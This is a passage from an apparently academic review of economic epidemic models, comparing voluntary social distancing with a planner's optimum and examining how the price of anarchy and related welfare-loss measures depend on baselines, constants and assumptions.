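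The same difficulty arises when people differ in other ways. Plank and colleagues consider only the total across the population. They note that reducing activity is especially burdensome for groups including people with low incomes, essential workers, the elderly, children and students, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. An optimum calculated for an average person could leave many of them worse off than free choice would.

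A suboptimal equilibrium does not by itself justify a cap on everybody's contact. In Cho's model, a uniform cap would restrain the infected only if it were below 3 contacts a day, and it would then also take contacts away from recovered people, who endanger nobody. Whether there is too much contact also depends on what the planner counts as a loss of welfare. Behaviour that is far from optimal when k is zero is close to optimal when k is large, so two people who agree about the disease could still disagree about whether there is too much contact if one of them places more weight on people's freedom to choose.

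### Both sides of a meeting

If nobody knows who is infected, the planner cannot simply keep the infected at home and must consider everyone's ordinary activity. *Static and dynamic inefficiencies in an optimizing model of epidemics* (Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides, 2023) analyses this case in a model with periods of about two weeks. People who catch the disease have no symptoms for one period, then suffer a one-off loss and become immune. Until then, they cannot tell whether they are susceptible or infected. The planner cannot tell either, so any difference between individuals' choices and the planner's comes from which consequences each takes into account.

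Each person chooses a level of social activity x, with utility φ(x) that is highest at x = 1. The number of contacts this produces depends on how active everybody else is. If all others choose x̄, each of them has m(x̄) contacts, so one unit of activity brings m(x̄)/x̄ contacts and a person who chooses x has x × m(x̄)/x̄. Leaving out discounting, which is slight over two weeks, the conditions are:

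Private: φ′(x) = (1 − p) × k × I × m(x)/x × L

Planner: φ′(x) = (1 − p) × k × I × m′(x) × (L + S × C)

p is the chance that the person has already caught the disease, k is now the chance that a contact with an infected person transmits it, and L is the private loss from infection. C is the loss to others, in later periods, from having more people infected and fewer susceptible.

The conditions differ in two places. The first is the difference between m(x)/x and m′(x), which Garibaldi and colleagues call a static externality because it arises within a single period. The second is C, which represents the dynamic externalities that arise over time.

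Whether there is a static externality depends on the returns to scale in contacts, meaning how the number of contacts changes when everybody becomes more active. If m(x) is proportional to x^α, the planner's m′(x) is α times the private m(x)/x. With constant returns (α = 1), the two are equal. An outing brings the same number of contacts however many other people are out, so one person's activity does not affect another's risk in that period. At a dinner for six, for example, each guest meets five others whether the rest of the town is busy or not. With increasing returns (α > 1), an outing brings more contacts when more people are out, so those who stay home protect those who go out. If a shopper at a market has half as many contacts when half of the other shoppers stay home, α is 2, and the planner counts twice the risk that a private person does, as in the one-period game.

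Elie and colleagues and Schnyder and colleagues in effect use an α of 1, and Plank and colleagues use 2. Garibaldi and colleagues examine which is more natural by imagining people who visit a fixed number of places at random, with infection possible whenever a susceptible and an infected person choose the same place. When infections are rare, the number of infections rises approximately with the square of activity. This favours an α near 2 for chance encounters, though α should be closer to 1 for planned meetings with the same few people.

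Increasing returns widen the difference between private and social risk, but they also make any given reduction in activity more effective. When Garibaldi and colleagues simulate free choice with an α of 2 instead of 1, people reduce their activity less in the middle of the epidemic, yet fewer are infected at the peak and in total. The planner's solution improves in a similar way, but it keeps activity slightly below normal for much longer.

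The static effect can even have the opposite sign. In Buckley and Vladimirsky's model, the risk per contact depends on infected people's share of all contacts, so a healthy person who goes out more makes each contact a little safer for others. Garibaldi and colleagues note that this effect might lead a planner to want immune people to be more active than normal under some kinds of meetings, although they leave the case aside. Whether free choice produces too much contact within a period therefore depends on how people meet as well as on their selfishness.

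### One infection leads to others

With constant returns, the planner's condition still contains C. Garibaldi and colleagues call the largest part of C the contagion externality. To calculate it, they suppose that when more people are infected today, the planner reduces everybody's activity enough to keep next period's infections unchanged. The externality is the utility that people lose through this reduction. For example, if the infected share rises from 1% to 1.1%, everybody has to cut their activity by about 9% when α is 1, and by about 5% when α is 2. The person who caught the disease bears almost none of this loss.

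Suppose that near the end of an epidemic each case infects r others on average, with r below 1. One extra case then leads to r further cases, those lead to r², and so on, for a total of r/(1 − r). This total is one further case when r is 0.5, but nine when r is 0.9. A self-interested person ignores all these further cases and counts the first case only when it is their own.

Garibaldi and colleagues isolate the effect of these later infections by simulating an epidemic with an R0 of 2.4, constant returns, no vaccine and no strain on hospitals. When an infection costs about a sixth of 1% of lifetime utility, the planner makes people distance more than they would choose to, especially just after the peak and during the recovery. In both cases the epidemic is practically over after about a year and a half, by which time 72% of the population have caught the disease under free choice and 64%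 under the planner. The planner therefore prevents more than half of the avoidable infections, which are those above the herd immunity threshold of 58%.

The timing agrees with Cho's result, even though Cho's planner knows who is infected and this one does not. In both models, susceptible people become less careful once infections have fallen, while a new case can still start a chain of infections. A new case at this final stage also causes more infections if earlier caution has left more people susceptible. With 28% of the population still susceptible, as at the end of the free-choice epidemic, r is 0.67 and one new case leads to about two more. With the planner's 36%, r is 0.86 and one new case leads to about six more.

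Counting the whole chain of infections overstates the harm earlier in the epidemic, when many of the people in the chain would soon have caught the disease from someone else. Their infection and recovery also bring the population closer to herd immunity, which gives the planner a reason to allow more contact. Garibaldi and colleagues find that this benefit dominates for much of the epidemic when an infection is five times as harmful.

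### Separate motives for intervention

The balance between these effects changes as an epidemic proceeds. Collard, Hellwig and colleagues (2020), in *The Hammer and the Dance*, follow it with a single quantity, the shadow price of infection risk. This is the amount of utility that a person, or the planner, would give up today for a small reduction in the risk of infection. For a person who doesn't know their own status, it is proportional to

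S × I × (private loss from infection).

S is the chance that a person is still susceptible, and I determines how likely they are to be exposed to the disease. The planner's formula is the same except that it uses the loss to the whole population. Comparing the two shows when people are less careful than the planner would like, and by how much.

In the main simulation, the disease has an R0 of 3.3, lasts three weeks and kills 0.5% of those infected. In the long run, the social cost of another infection is about five times the private cost. Because Collard and colleagues chose parameters that make spill-overs within a single week cancel out, the whole difference comes from later infections. They also study the limiting case of a disease that spreads infinitely fast, where the planner holds the reproduction number at exactly 1. Each infection then leads to another without end, so the social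 cost becomes infinitely larger than the private cost. Early in the main simulation, however, the value of immunity pushes the social cost below the private cost for a while.

Collard and colleagues include an effect that the other models leave out: staying at home can harm other people as well as protect them. Someone who stops going to restaurants reduces the risk to other diners but also the income of the staff. In any one period, private choices are efficient only if these economic effects on others exactly offset the infections that people cause. Collard and colleagues therefore recommend judging activities by the ratio of the two effects. They would restrict large social events, restaurants and non-essential travel, which spread infection while doing relatively little for the rest of the economy, and protect banking, basic research and online services. Groceries, healthcare and education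 have large effects of both kinds and need careful management. These classifications are illustrative, not estimated, but they show why a planner might not want to reduce all contact equally.

Crowded hospitals strengthen the case for less contact. Collard and colleagues assume that the death rate among infected people doubles when 1% of the population is infected. Each additional patient then makes the illness more dangerous for every other patient, a harm that individuals don't take into account. The planner responds with strong restrictions from the start. Self-interested people also cut contact sharply, but only after infections and the death rate have risen, and many more of them die than under the planner.

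The prospect of a vaccine also widens the gap between the contact people choose and the contact a planner would choose. Without a vaccine, preventing an infection may only postpone it, since the population must reach herd immunity in any case. If a vaccine is likely to arrive soon, people who would have been infected later might avoid the disease altogether, so each infection prevented today prevents more infections later. Collard and colleagues assume a vaccine has a 1 in 52 chance of arriving each week, an expected wait of one year. The planner then imposes strong restrictions at once, while private behaviour hardly changes. If the expected wait is two years, the planner delays the peak by only a few weeks.

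Garibaldi and colleagues find the same contrast when the expected wait for a vaccine is about 40 weeks, close to the 37 weeks between Britain's first lockdown and its approval of a Covid-19 vaccine. They use the higher cost of infection, at which people are more careful than the planner for much of the epidemic if no vaccine is expected. The prospect of a vaccine makes the planner much more careful than they are. The planner's restrictions are so strong that around 80% of the population would still be susceptible if no vaccine had arrived after nearly four years, which has a probability of about 0.5% in their model.

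## Can voluntary behaviour be too cautious?

When people choose for themselves, they ignore the infections they pass on, which is the case against free choice. They also ignore some of the good that their contacts do for others. Someone who catches the disease and recovers can no longer spread it, and someone who goes out may provide company or business. If these benefits outweigh the harm from the infections, people left to themselves have too little contact.

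### Immunity

Garibaldi and colleagues use the term immunity externality for the effect of one person's infection on everybody else's future risk. Suppose R0 is 2.4, transmission is proportional to activity, and half the population is still susceptible. Infections then stay level if everybody keeps their activity at 83% of normal. Once another 1% of the population has recovered, activity can rise to 85% without infections growing. A person deciding whether to risk infection does not count this gain to others.

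Without a vaccine, at most about 42% of the population can escape such a disease for good. Everyone has a reason to be more careful than others, because it improves their own chances of escaping. But this extra care mostly changes who escapes rather than how many do, while everyone gives up contact and the epidemic lasts longer. Garibaldi and colleagues call this a "rat race to shield".

In their simulation of a harmful infection, which lowers lifetime utility by five sixths of 1%, people are so careful that the population takes 60 two-week periods, or about 2.3 years, to reach the herd immunity threshold. For most of the first 50 periods, the planner allows more activity than people choose. Towards the end the planner is stricter, and 58.3% of people catch the disease in total, compared with 60% under free choice.

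People are too cautious when the disease is severe because their fear already keeps total infections close to the minimum, so extra caution mainly delays infections. When the disease is mild, they are not cautious enough, and infections go well past the threshold, so the planner can still prevent many of them. People can also be less cautious than the planner would like when the disease is severe, since crowded hospitals are a reason to hold infections down early.

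The argument holds only if no vaccine is expected. Suppose a vaccine has a 5% chance of arriving in each two-week period. An effect one period from now then has a 95% chance of still mattering, but an effect 40 periods from now has only a 13% chance. An extra infection does much of its harm soon, through the cases it leads to, while the benefit of ending the epidemic earlier comes late. A likely vaccine therefore removes more of the benefit than of the harm, which is why it reverses the result.

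Immunity also has to last for voluntary behaviour to be too cautious. *Rational Disinhibition and Externalities in Prevention* (Toxvaerd, 2019) studies a disease that people can catch again after recovering, and finds that they generally expose themselves too much.

### Strict early, relaxed later

*The Mechanics of Individually- and Socially-Optimal Decisions during an Epidemic* (Vandenbroucke, 2021) finds that a planner would be stricter than individuals at first and more relaxed later. In this model, people meet others mainly through work. Someone who worked every waking hour would have 60 contacts a day, someone who never worked would have one, and in normal times people choose 22. Infected people spread the disease unknowingly for five days on average, then develop symptoms and go into quarantine.

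Early on, the planner cuts contact more than individuals do, because each infection prevented means fewer infectious people later. The infectious share peaks at 3% of the population instead of 24%. Later, the planner raises contact above what people choose, and for a time above 22 contacts a day. No self-interested person would choose that many, because the extra contacts would lower their utility and raise their risk of infection.

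Vandenbroucke gives two reasons for the later relaxation. When few people are infectious, extra contact causes few infections. Recovered people also make meetings safer for others, because infection depends on the share of contacts that are with infectious people. For example, if 10% of the active population are infectious, 50% susceptible and 40% recovered, and all have equal contact, 1 meeting in 10 is with an infectious person. If recovered people doubled their contact, the share would fall to 1 in 14.

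Recovered people ignore this effect and return to 22 contacts a day. Vandenbroucke leaves that choice to them, but notes that a planner who controlled it would want them to have more contacts, even though this would leave them somewhat worse off. This is a clear case of too little contact, but it concerns people who are already immune, and it holds only if meetings with them replace other meetings instead of adding to them.

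The later relaxation is weaker evidence that susceptible people are too cautious. The infectious share falls back to its starting level of 0.1% on day 67 under free choice and on day 224 under the planner, so on most later dates the comparison is between a finished epidemic under free choice and a continuing one under the planner. Garibaldi and colleagues warn about this problem in their own comparison. Whether contact ever rises above normal also depends on the parameters, which are extreme here. The daily chances of death and recovery imply that about two thirds of people with symptoms die. Even under the planner, 95.2% of the population catch the disease, compared with 99.5% under free choice. Vandenbroucke presents the simulation as a numerical example, not a study of Covid-19.

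When infection is very harmful, the planner in Garibaldi and colleagues' model follows the opposite order, starting relaxed and ending strict. The difference probably comes from how much people restrain themselves early on. In Vandenbroucke's model, infections rise sharply under free choice, partly because people who suspect they are already infected have less to gain from caution. The planner therefore has many infections to prevent at the start.

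### Contact that benefits the other person

Toxvaerd (2021), in *Contacts, Altruism and Competing Externalities*, distinguishes incidental contacts, such as sharing a lift with a stranger, from essential ones, such as a waiter serving a customer. Two people each decide whether to be active, which is worth 1 to each of them. If the contact is essential, they get this benefit only when both are active. When they meet, they face risks r₁ and r₂ of catching the disease from each other, and an infection costs b. For two self-interested people, the conditions are:

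| | Incidental contact | Essential contact |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose to be active if | br₁ and br₂ are both at most 1 | br₁ and br₂ are both at most 1 |
| The planner wants both active if | b(r₁ + r₂) is at most 1 | b(r₁ + r₂) is at most 2 |
| Possible error | Too much contact | Too little contact |

The planner's limits differ because someone who avoids the lift doesn't stop the other person from using it, but a customer who stays at home leaves the waiter with nobody to serve.

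Essential contact is therefore too low only when one person's expected loss is above 1 and the two losses add up to less than 2. Suppose b is 4, the waiter's risk is 5% and the customer's is 30%. Meeting would give the waiter a net gain of 0.8 and the customer a net loss of 0.2, so the customer stays away even though their combined gain would be 0.6. If the customer's risk were 50%, the customer's net loss would be 1, which exceeds the waiter's gain, so staying away would be better for the two combined.

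Altruism has opposite effects on the two kinds of contact. A customer who valued the waiter's gain at more than a quarter of their own would come after all, while someone who cared about a stranger's health would be more likely to avoid the lift. Subsidies could have a similar effect to altruism, and Toxvaerd suggests using both subsidies and penalties alongside direct restrictions.

The result depends heavily on the model having only two people, so that nobody passes the disease on to a third. In the first example, the meeting causes 0.35 infections on average, at a private cost of 1.4. If an infection cost society more than about 1.43 times what it costs the person infected, the total cost would exceed the benefit of 2, and the customer would be right to stay away. In Collard and colleagues' main simulation, that ratio is about five in the long run.

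McAdams (2020), in *Nash SIR*, includes the benefit of company in a model of a full epidemic. An outing is worth v + wA to the person who makes it, where v is the value of things that do not depend on others, such as a walk, w is the value of company, and A is the population's average activity. McAdams notes that very early in the epidemic, other people's distancing would do more harm than good, because it would reduce social life while preventing few infections. But at that stage people's own risk is so low that nobody in the model chooses to distance.

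McAdams does not calculate a social optimum, but the model's equations imply that people who hold back are never too cautious, however much they enjoy company, if later infections and immunity are left aside. People without symptoms don't know whether they are infected, and an outing is as likely to lead them to infect someone else as to become infected themselves. If they hold back only partly, they must be indifferent about one more outing, so its expected harm to them equals its benefit to them, v + wA. If infection is equally harmful to everyone, the expected harm to others is also v + wA, but others gain only wA from the company. The extra outing therefore leaves others worse off by v.

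That result would not hold if people knew they were susceptible. They could not infect anyone on today's outing, so its immediate effect on others would be purely beneficial. The outing would harm others only later, if the people who went out caught the disease and passed it on.

### Several possible epidemics

McAdams's game can have several equilibria, but for any given state of the epidemic and loss from infection, there is only one in which everyone without a history of symptoms behaves alike. The multiple equilibria therefore don't arise from people copying one another on a given day. If people value company so much that they would follow others in staying at home, going out is worth the risk even when few others are out, so everybody goes out.

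The loss from infection, however, depends on how much other people will go out later, and more than one outcome may be possible. People who know they are immune can go out freely, which is worth more when others are out too. If people expect others to mostly stay home over the coming year, immunity is worth less and they have more reason to avoid infection now. McAdams concludes that political leaders can affect the epidemic by shaping what people expect of one another, as well as through orders and vaccines.

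McAdams, Song and Zou (2022), in *Equilibrium Social Activity during an Epidemic*, show that the same disease can have equilibria with very different levels of infection. They consider a disease from which nobody recovers, such as an untreatable form of tuberculosis, in a population with births and deaths. If there are social benefits and the disease is severe enough, there are always several equilibria. In one numerical example, about 90% of the population are infected in the only equilibrium with a constant level of infection. In other equilibria, behaviour keeps oscillating and about 20% are infected in the long run.

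People born into the constant equilibrium are no better off than if they could never go out, because the risk of infection cancels all the benefit of going out. Some of the oscillating equilibria are better for everyone at birth. But the constant equilibrium has far more infection, so it is not simply too cautious. McAdams and colleagues find that, without social benefits, an epidemic that starts with few infections has only one equilibrium.

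### A riskier pool of partners

A person's caution can also change whom other people meet. Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, argues that a higher risk of HIV gives people with few sexual partners a reason to have fewer still, but may make people with many partners fatalistic, so that they cut back only slightly or even take more partners. If people with few partners cut back by a larger proportion than people with many, the partners who remain available are more likely to be infected.

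Suppose that 900 people have one new partner a year and 100 people have ten, with everyone drawing partners at random from the same pool. An infected partner transmits the virus with a probability of 2%. Infected people leave the population after ten years on average, and healthy newcomers replace them. Now let the 900 halve their number of partners while the 100 change nothing:

| | Before | Straight after the change | Long run |
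|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a partner is infected | 8% | 10% | 21% |
| Infected among the 900 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Infected among the 100 | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Infected in the whole population | 2.8% | 2.8% | 4.8% |

At first, the 900 face less risk than before, because they have half as many partners and each partner is only slightly more likely to be infected. But the 100 now meet each other more often. If each person is counted once per partnership, the average number of partners rises from 5.7 to 7.1 a year, so each new case leads to more infections. In the long run, even the 900 are more likely to be infected than before they cut back. Even so, any one of them who went back to one partner a year would increase their own risk.

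The outcome is sensitive to the numbers. If the transmission probability were 3% instead of 2%, the same change would reduce infections in the whole population from 11.3% to 10.3%, although infections among the 100 would still rise. In the original example, the virus would die out if the 100 also halved their number of partners.

Preliminary calculations from survey data in *Can Having Fewer Partners Increase Prevalence of Aids?* suggest that most people have so few partners that having even fewer would increase long-run infection. A small trial could easily miss this effect, because a few participants barely change the pool of available partners. *An Equilibrium Model of the African HIV/AIDS Epidemic*, which models Malawi, makes the broader point that small field experiments usually leave out such effects.

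The argument holds only if people with many partners replace those who withdraw. This is plausible for sexually transmitted diseases but less so for respiratory ones. When careful customers avoid a bar, the remaining customers mostly have fewer contacts rather than replacing the lost ones with riskier ones.

### Telling which way the error goes

In an equilibrium where people can adjust their contact freely, the benefit to a person of slightly more contact equals the cost of their own added risk. Whether more contact would raise total welfare therefore depends on its effect on everybody else:

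effect on others = social and economic benefits + value of added immunity + change in the safety of others' meetings − cost of infections passed on

People have too much contact if the total is negative and too little if it is positive. The harm from infections has to include later cases, and the value of immunity should include only benefits that arrive before a vaccine or before immunity wanes. An all-or-nothing choice such as the customer's requires comparing the other party's gain, minus any harm to third parties, with the customer's own loss.

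The sign can differ between people and dates. It is negative for someone who unknowingly carries a dangerous disease shortly before a vaccine arrives, unless others benefit greatly from the contact. It is positive for an immune person whose presence makes other people's meetings safer. If there are several equilibria, the test shows only whether a small change from one of them would help. Finding the best equilibrium requires comparing total welfare.

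## How is the loss from individual choice measured?

Measuring the loss from free choice means comparing total cost or welfare with what the social optimum would give. In the one-period game, each person's cost is 1 if nobody responds to the disease, 5/9 under voluntary behaviour and 1/2 at the optimum. These costs give three measures:

- The cost difference per person is 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18, or about 0.06.
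- The price of anarchy is 5/9 ÷ 1/2 = 10/9, so free choice costs 11% more than it needs to.
- The share of the attainable gain that voluntary behaviour already captures is (1 − 5/9) ÷ (1 − 1/2) = 8/9.

*The Calculation and Simulation of the Price of Anarchy for Network Formation* (2011) uses "price of anarchy" for both a ratio and a difference, while Elie and colleagues call the difference the "cost of anarchy".

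The measures can disagree about which disease makes free choice more harmful. This is what happens in the one-period game if infection becomes four times as harmful:

| | Original disease | Four times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with no response | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Cost under voluntary behaviour | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Cost at the optimum | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Cost difference | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Price of anarchy | 1.11 | 1.11 |
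| Share of attainable gain captured | 89% | 97% |

With the more harmful disease, each person loses 60% more through free choice, yet the price of anarchy is the same and voluntary behaviour captures a larger share of the attainable gain. That share can be close to 100% even when the remaining loss is large, because doing nothing would be far worse. The difference in welfare between the optimum and free choice is the most useful figure for deciding whether a policy is worth its cost, because it is in the same units as that cost.

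### Adding a fixed cost

Suppose everybody also loses 1 for a reason unrelated to their contacts. The three costs become 2, 14/9 and 3/2. Nobody behaves differently, and each person still loses 1/18 through free choice, but the price of anarchy falls from 10/9 to 28/27, which makes free choice seem to raise costs by 4% instead of 11%. The difference and the share don't change, because the added cost cancels out in both.

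*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that even theoretical limits on the ratio depend on such constants. In the games it studies, the cost of using a road or a machine rises in a straight line with the number of users. The price of anarchy is at most 2.5 if that line starts at zero or above, but it has no limit if the line may start below zero, even when the cost is positive for every possible number of users.

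In an epidemic, the fixed cost can be that of the infections that no policy in the model could prevent. In Elie and colleagues' main simulation, at least half the population must catch the disease and each infection costs 300 units, so an average of 150 units per person is unavoidable. The price of anarchy is about 1.06 with this cost included and 1.22 without it.

Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, illustrate the same problem with an access road that all drivers must take before they choose a route. The longer the access road, the closer the ratio is to 1. They suggest dividing the savings at the optimum by the savings in equilibrium, both measured relative to a reference cost. With the no-response outcome as the reference, the one-period game gives 9/8, the reciprocal of the 8/9 above. An added constant no longer affects the result, but the choice of reference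 still does, and a reference cost of 2 would give 27/26.

### Utilities near zero

Ratios of utilities are less stable still, because total utility can be zero or negative. Suppose that people get 10 units each under free choice and 20 at the optimum. Subtracting the same amount from both leaves behaviour unchanged, but it can give almost any ratio:

| Subtracted | Free choice | Optimum | Optimum ÷ free choice |
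|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | undefined |
| 15 | −5 | 5 | −1 |
| 30 | −20 | −10 | 0.5 |

The optimum is better by 10 units in every row.

Epidemic models can have this problem. In Cho's model, a day of illness is about as bad as a healthy day is good, so the daily total is close to zero when half the population is infected. In *Dynamic Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic* (Kordonis, Lagos and Papavassilopoulos, 2021), a person's cost is the harm from infection minus their enjoyment of contact, so it can be negative.

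*Prophylaxis of Epidemic Spreading with Transient Dynamics* (Bouveret and Mandel, 2020) models people who pay to make the links in their network less contagious. Welfare is never positive in this game, so the price of anarchy is a ratio of absolute values. Bouveret and Mandel drop a constant from everyone's utility to simplify the notation, which doesn't affect anyone's choices but moves the ratio slightly towards 1.

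Adding up different people's utilities is also difficult. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, explain that the standard theory of choice under risk fixes neither the zero point nor the scale of a person's utility. In their two-person example, tripling one person's utility changes the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8, although both people behave as before. If the two people's gains over a baseline are multiplied instead, the ratio is 9/4 whether or not one person's utility is tripled. But this method treats doubling anyone's gain as equally valuable, however small the gain was, which is itself a judgement about fairness.

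### Measures that do not compare total costs

The gap between the private and the social cost of an infection measures how far people's incentives are from the planner's. It is useful for setting a tax or subsidy but is a poor guide to the total loss. In the one-period game, the planner gives infection risk twice the weight that individuals do, yet free choice raises total cost only 11% above its minimum, because total cost changes little near that point. The gap also depends on how many people an action affects. In Bouveret and Mandel's equilibrium, spending on a link depends on the benefit to whoever gains most from it, whereas at the social optimum it depends on the sum of everybody's benefits.

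Economists often convert a loss of welfare into a consumption equivalent, which is the percentage increase in consumption that would make people as well off under free choice as they would be at the optimum. Adding a constant to utility doesn't affect this measure, because it depends only on the difference between the two outcomes. The percentage does depend on the period used, so a loss worth 1% of one year's consumption is worth about 0.02% a year when spread over 50 years. The conversion also requires a value for how much consumption people would give up to avoid illness or death.

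Physical outcomes such as deaths, peak infections and the final size of the epidemic (the share of people who ever catch the disease) don't require this conversion. But they leave out what people give up to avoid infection. A cap of zero would be the best policy in the one-period game if it were judged by infections alone.

The ranking of policies can also depend on which physical outcome is measured. When Elie and colleagues add a period during which infected people are not yet contagious, fewer people catch the disease at the social optimum than under free choice, but the peak is higher. Someone who looked only at the peak would prefer free choice. The planner in their model does not account for crowded hospitals, and they note that doing so would lead to a lower peak.

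### Choosing the equilibrium and the planner

If a game has several equilibria, the standard price of anarchy uses the worst one. In one of Piliouras and colleagues' examples, two people lose 1 each in one equilibrium and w each in another, where w can be any number above 1. The price of anarchy is therefore w, even though free choice can also lead to the best outcome. If people start from a random point and adjust their behaviour over time, their expected loss is at most twice the minimum possible, however large w is.

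The measured loss also depends on what the planner knows. In Cho's model, if two people out of 100 are infected, a planner who can identify them can isolate them at a loss of about 3.5 units of utility a day. A planner who must reduce everybody's contacts by the same proportion has to cut them to just under half of normal merely to stop infections from growing, at a loss of about 17 units a day. Free choice looks much worse compared with the first planner's policy. Part of the measured loss comes from individuals' lack of information if the planner knows more than they do. If they know more than the planner, free choice could even lead to a smaller loss than the supposed optimum.

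Most calculations of the optimum also leave out the cost of controlling people's behaviour, although Bremaud and Ullmo see this cost as the reason governments turn to lockdowns instead of the optimum. In the one-period game, a cap of 1/2 saves 0.056 per person. If enforcing it cost 0.06 per person, people would be better off without the cap.

### Time and the value of life

A longer time horizon makes a ratio of utilities look smaller. Suppose each person gets 130 units of utility over a 100-day epidemic under free choice and 150 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.15. If the calculation also covers the following year of normal life, at 2.24 units a day as in Cho's model, the ratio falls to 1.02. A ratio of costs wouldn't change, because normal life adds nothing to either cost.

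The time horizon can also change which policy is best. In Plank and colleagues' model, if R0 is 1.5 and an infection costs 12,000 dollars, any response that ends in herd immunity costs at least 4,000 dollars per person, because at least a third of the population catches the disease. Keeping infections close to zero until a vaccine arrives costs about 4.30 dollars per person per day if testing and contact tracing reduce transmission by a fifth. That comes to about 1,300 dollars per person if the vaccine takes 300 days and 4,300 if it takes 1,000. The measured loss from free choice is therefore much larger if a vaccine is coming soon and the planner is allowed to wait for it. Bremaud and colleagues find that the best strategy can switch abruptly as the date of the vaccine changes.

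The measured loss depends on the cost assigned to an infection, which includes the value put on life and health. Plank and colleagues infer this cost from how much people changed their behaviour, and also estimate it by adding financial costs to the value of the healthy life lost through illness and death. If a planner values health more than the people concerned do, part of the measured loss comes from that difference in values.

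In the one-period game, if infection is twice as harmful and everybody agrees that it is, the price of anarchy is 9/8. If only the planner thinks so, people keep their contact at 2/3. The planner then calculates a cost of 1 under free choice and 2/3 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 3/2. Most of this apparent loss comes from the disagreement about how harmful infection is.

### Averages and losers

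An average can hide the fact that some people are worse off, such as those infected at the outset in Cho's model. Kordonis and colleagues find that stricter caps help vulnerable people at the expense of the less vulnerable, so the cap with the lowest average cost may not be best for either group.

Different ways of combining people's gains can also lead to different policies. In a two-driver example from their work on traffic, Shilov and colleagues compare a road with and without a toll. The toll raises the price of anarchy from 1.055 to 1.086 when they add the drivers' savings, lowers it from 1.134 to 1.057 when they multiply the savings, and leaves it at 1.143 when they consider only the worse-off driver. Whether the toll helps therefore depends on a choice about fairness that isn't visible in the price of anarchy alone.

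### The baseline for judging a cap

This table compares caps in the one-period game with both possible baselines, no response and voluntary behaviour:

| Cap | Total cost | Saving compared with no response | Saving compared with voluntary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.44 |

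Using no response as the baseline overstates the benefit in every row by 0.44, the amount people would save on their own. The best cap appears nine times as beneficial as it is. A cap of 0.9 seems to work well although it changes nothing, and a cap of 0.2 seems helpful although it makes people worse off.

In Plank and colleagues' model, central restrictions add little benefit over voluntary behaviour when each infection causes only a small loss. But the voluntary behaviour is itself the model's prediction, and real people may be less careful. If people in the one-period game actually kept their contact at 0.8, each would lose 0.68 without a cap. A cap of 0.5 would then reduce each person's loss by 0.18, about three times the reduction measured from the Nash equilibrium.

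## How large is the loss in published models?

In published models, the loss from free choice ranges from nothing to more than a third of the total welfare lost in the epidemic, and theoretical work on networks allows for far larger losses. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the planner can achieve. A planner who can hold infections down until a cure arrives improves welfare much more than one who can only reach herd immunity with fewer infections.

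### Waiting for a cure

Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, estimate the average American's loss from Covid-19 under free choice and under an optimal policy. The modelled epidemic starts on 13 March 2020, when the United States declared a national emergency. R0 is 3.1, and people are infectious for a week on average. People know when they have recovered, but until then they cannot tell whether they are susceptible or infected. Each day there is the same small chance that a cure arrives and removes all further risk, and the expected wait is a year and a half.

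If a is a person's activity and 1 is normal, their daily utility is

u(a) = log a − a + 1.

Farboodi and colleagues set utility from social activity at zero when activity is normal and below zero when it is reduced. They value each unit of utility at $123, so living at 60% of normal activity costs about $14 a day. An infection costs about $24,000, which is a 0.62% chance of death multiplied by $3.9 million, their value for the 14.5 years of life that a typical victim loses.

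Transmission depends on the square of activity, so the planner counts the immediate risk from contact twice, as in the one-period game. The planner also counts the further cases that each infection causes. The resulting epidemics are very different:

| | No response | Free choice | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak share infected | 31% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| Time until the peak | 36 days | 50 days | Almost a year |
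| Deaths by 1 July 2020 | 1,925,000 | 564,000 | 5,500 |
| Health cost per person | $21,223 | $11,374 | $860 |
| Cost of lost contact per person | $0 | $1,277 | $7,227 |
| Total cost per person | $21,223 | $12,652 | $8,087 |

When people choose for themselves, they live almost normally until about 0.1% of the population is infected. They then cut their activity by up to 40% over about four weeks and start to relax soon after the peak. The planner cuts activity by 39% on the first day and relaxes so slowly that, without a cure, some restrictions would last for decades.

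The planner acts at once because utility is flat around normal activity, so small initial cuts barely reduce it, and delaying the epidemic leaves more time for a cure to be found. A self-interested person has little reason to do the same, because only about one person in 19,000 is infected on the first day and the risk of catching the disease is negligible.

Free choice costs $4,565 more per person than the optimum, a price of anarchy of 1.56. Compared with no response, it still saves 65% as much as the planner does. About 90% of the cost under free choice comes from illness and death, while about 90% of the planner's cost comes from lost contact.

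Once infections start to fall, they fall slowly in both cases. The effective reproduction number never drops below 0.935 under free choice or 0.996 under the planner. Under free choice, this is partly because people become more careful when infections rise and go out more when infections fall. Farboodi and colleagues assume that distancing cannot eradicate the disease, because it could return from animals. The planner therefore does not push infections down faster, since driving them very low would only postpone the next outbreak.

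A much simpler policy, keeping everyone's activity at 57% of normal until a cure arrives, stops infections from taking off and costs $8,412 per person in total, only 4% above the minimum. The reduction in activity costs about $16.40 a day. After allowing for discounting and the chance of a cure, this is equivalent to paying that amount for about 507 days, or $8,300 in total. Most of the planner's gain therefore comes from preventing the first wave, and adjusting activity over time adds little.

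The size of the gain is sensitive to the assumptions. Farboodi and colleagues change one at a time:

| Change | Free choice | Optimum | Difference | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,652 | $8,087 | $4,565 | 1.56 |
| Large cuts in activity cost less | $11,384 | $5,830 | $5,554 | 1.95 |
| 1% infected at the start | $13,072 | $9,016 | $4,056 | 1.45 |
| Infection half as costly | $7,373 | $6,300 | $1,073 | 1.17 |
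| Expected wait for a cure twice as long | $14,834 | $12,618 | $2,216 | 1.18 |
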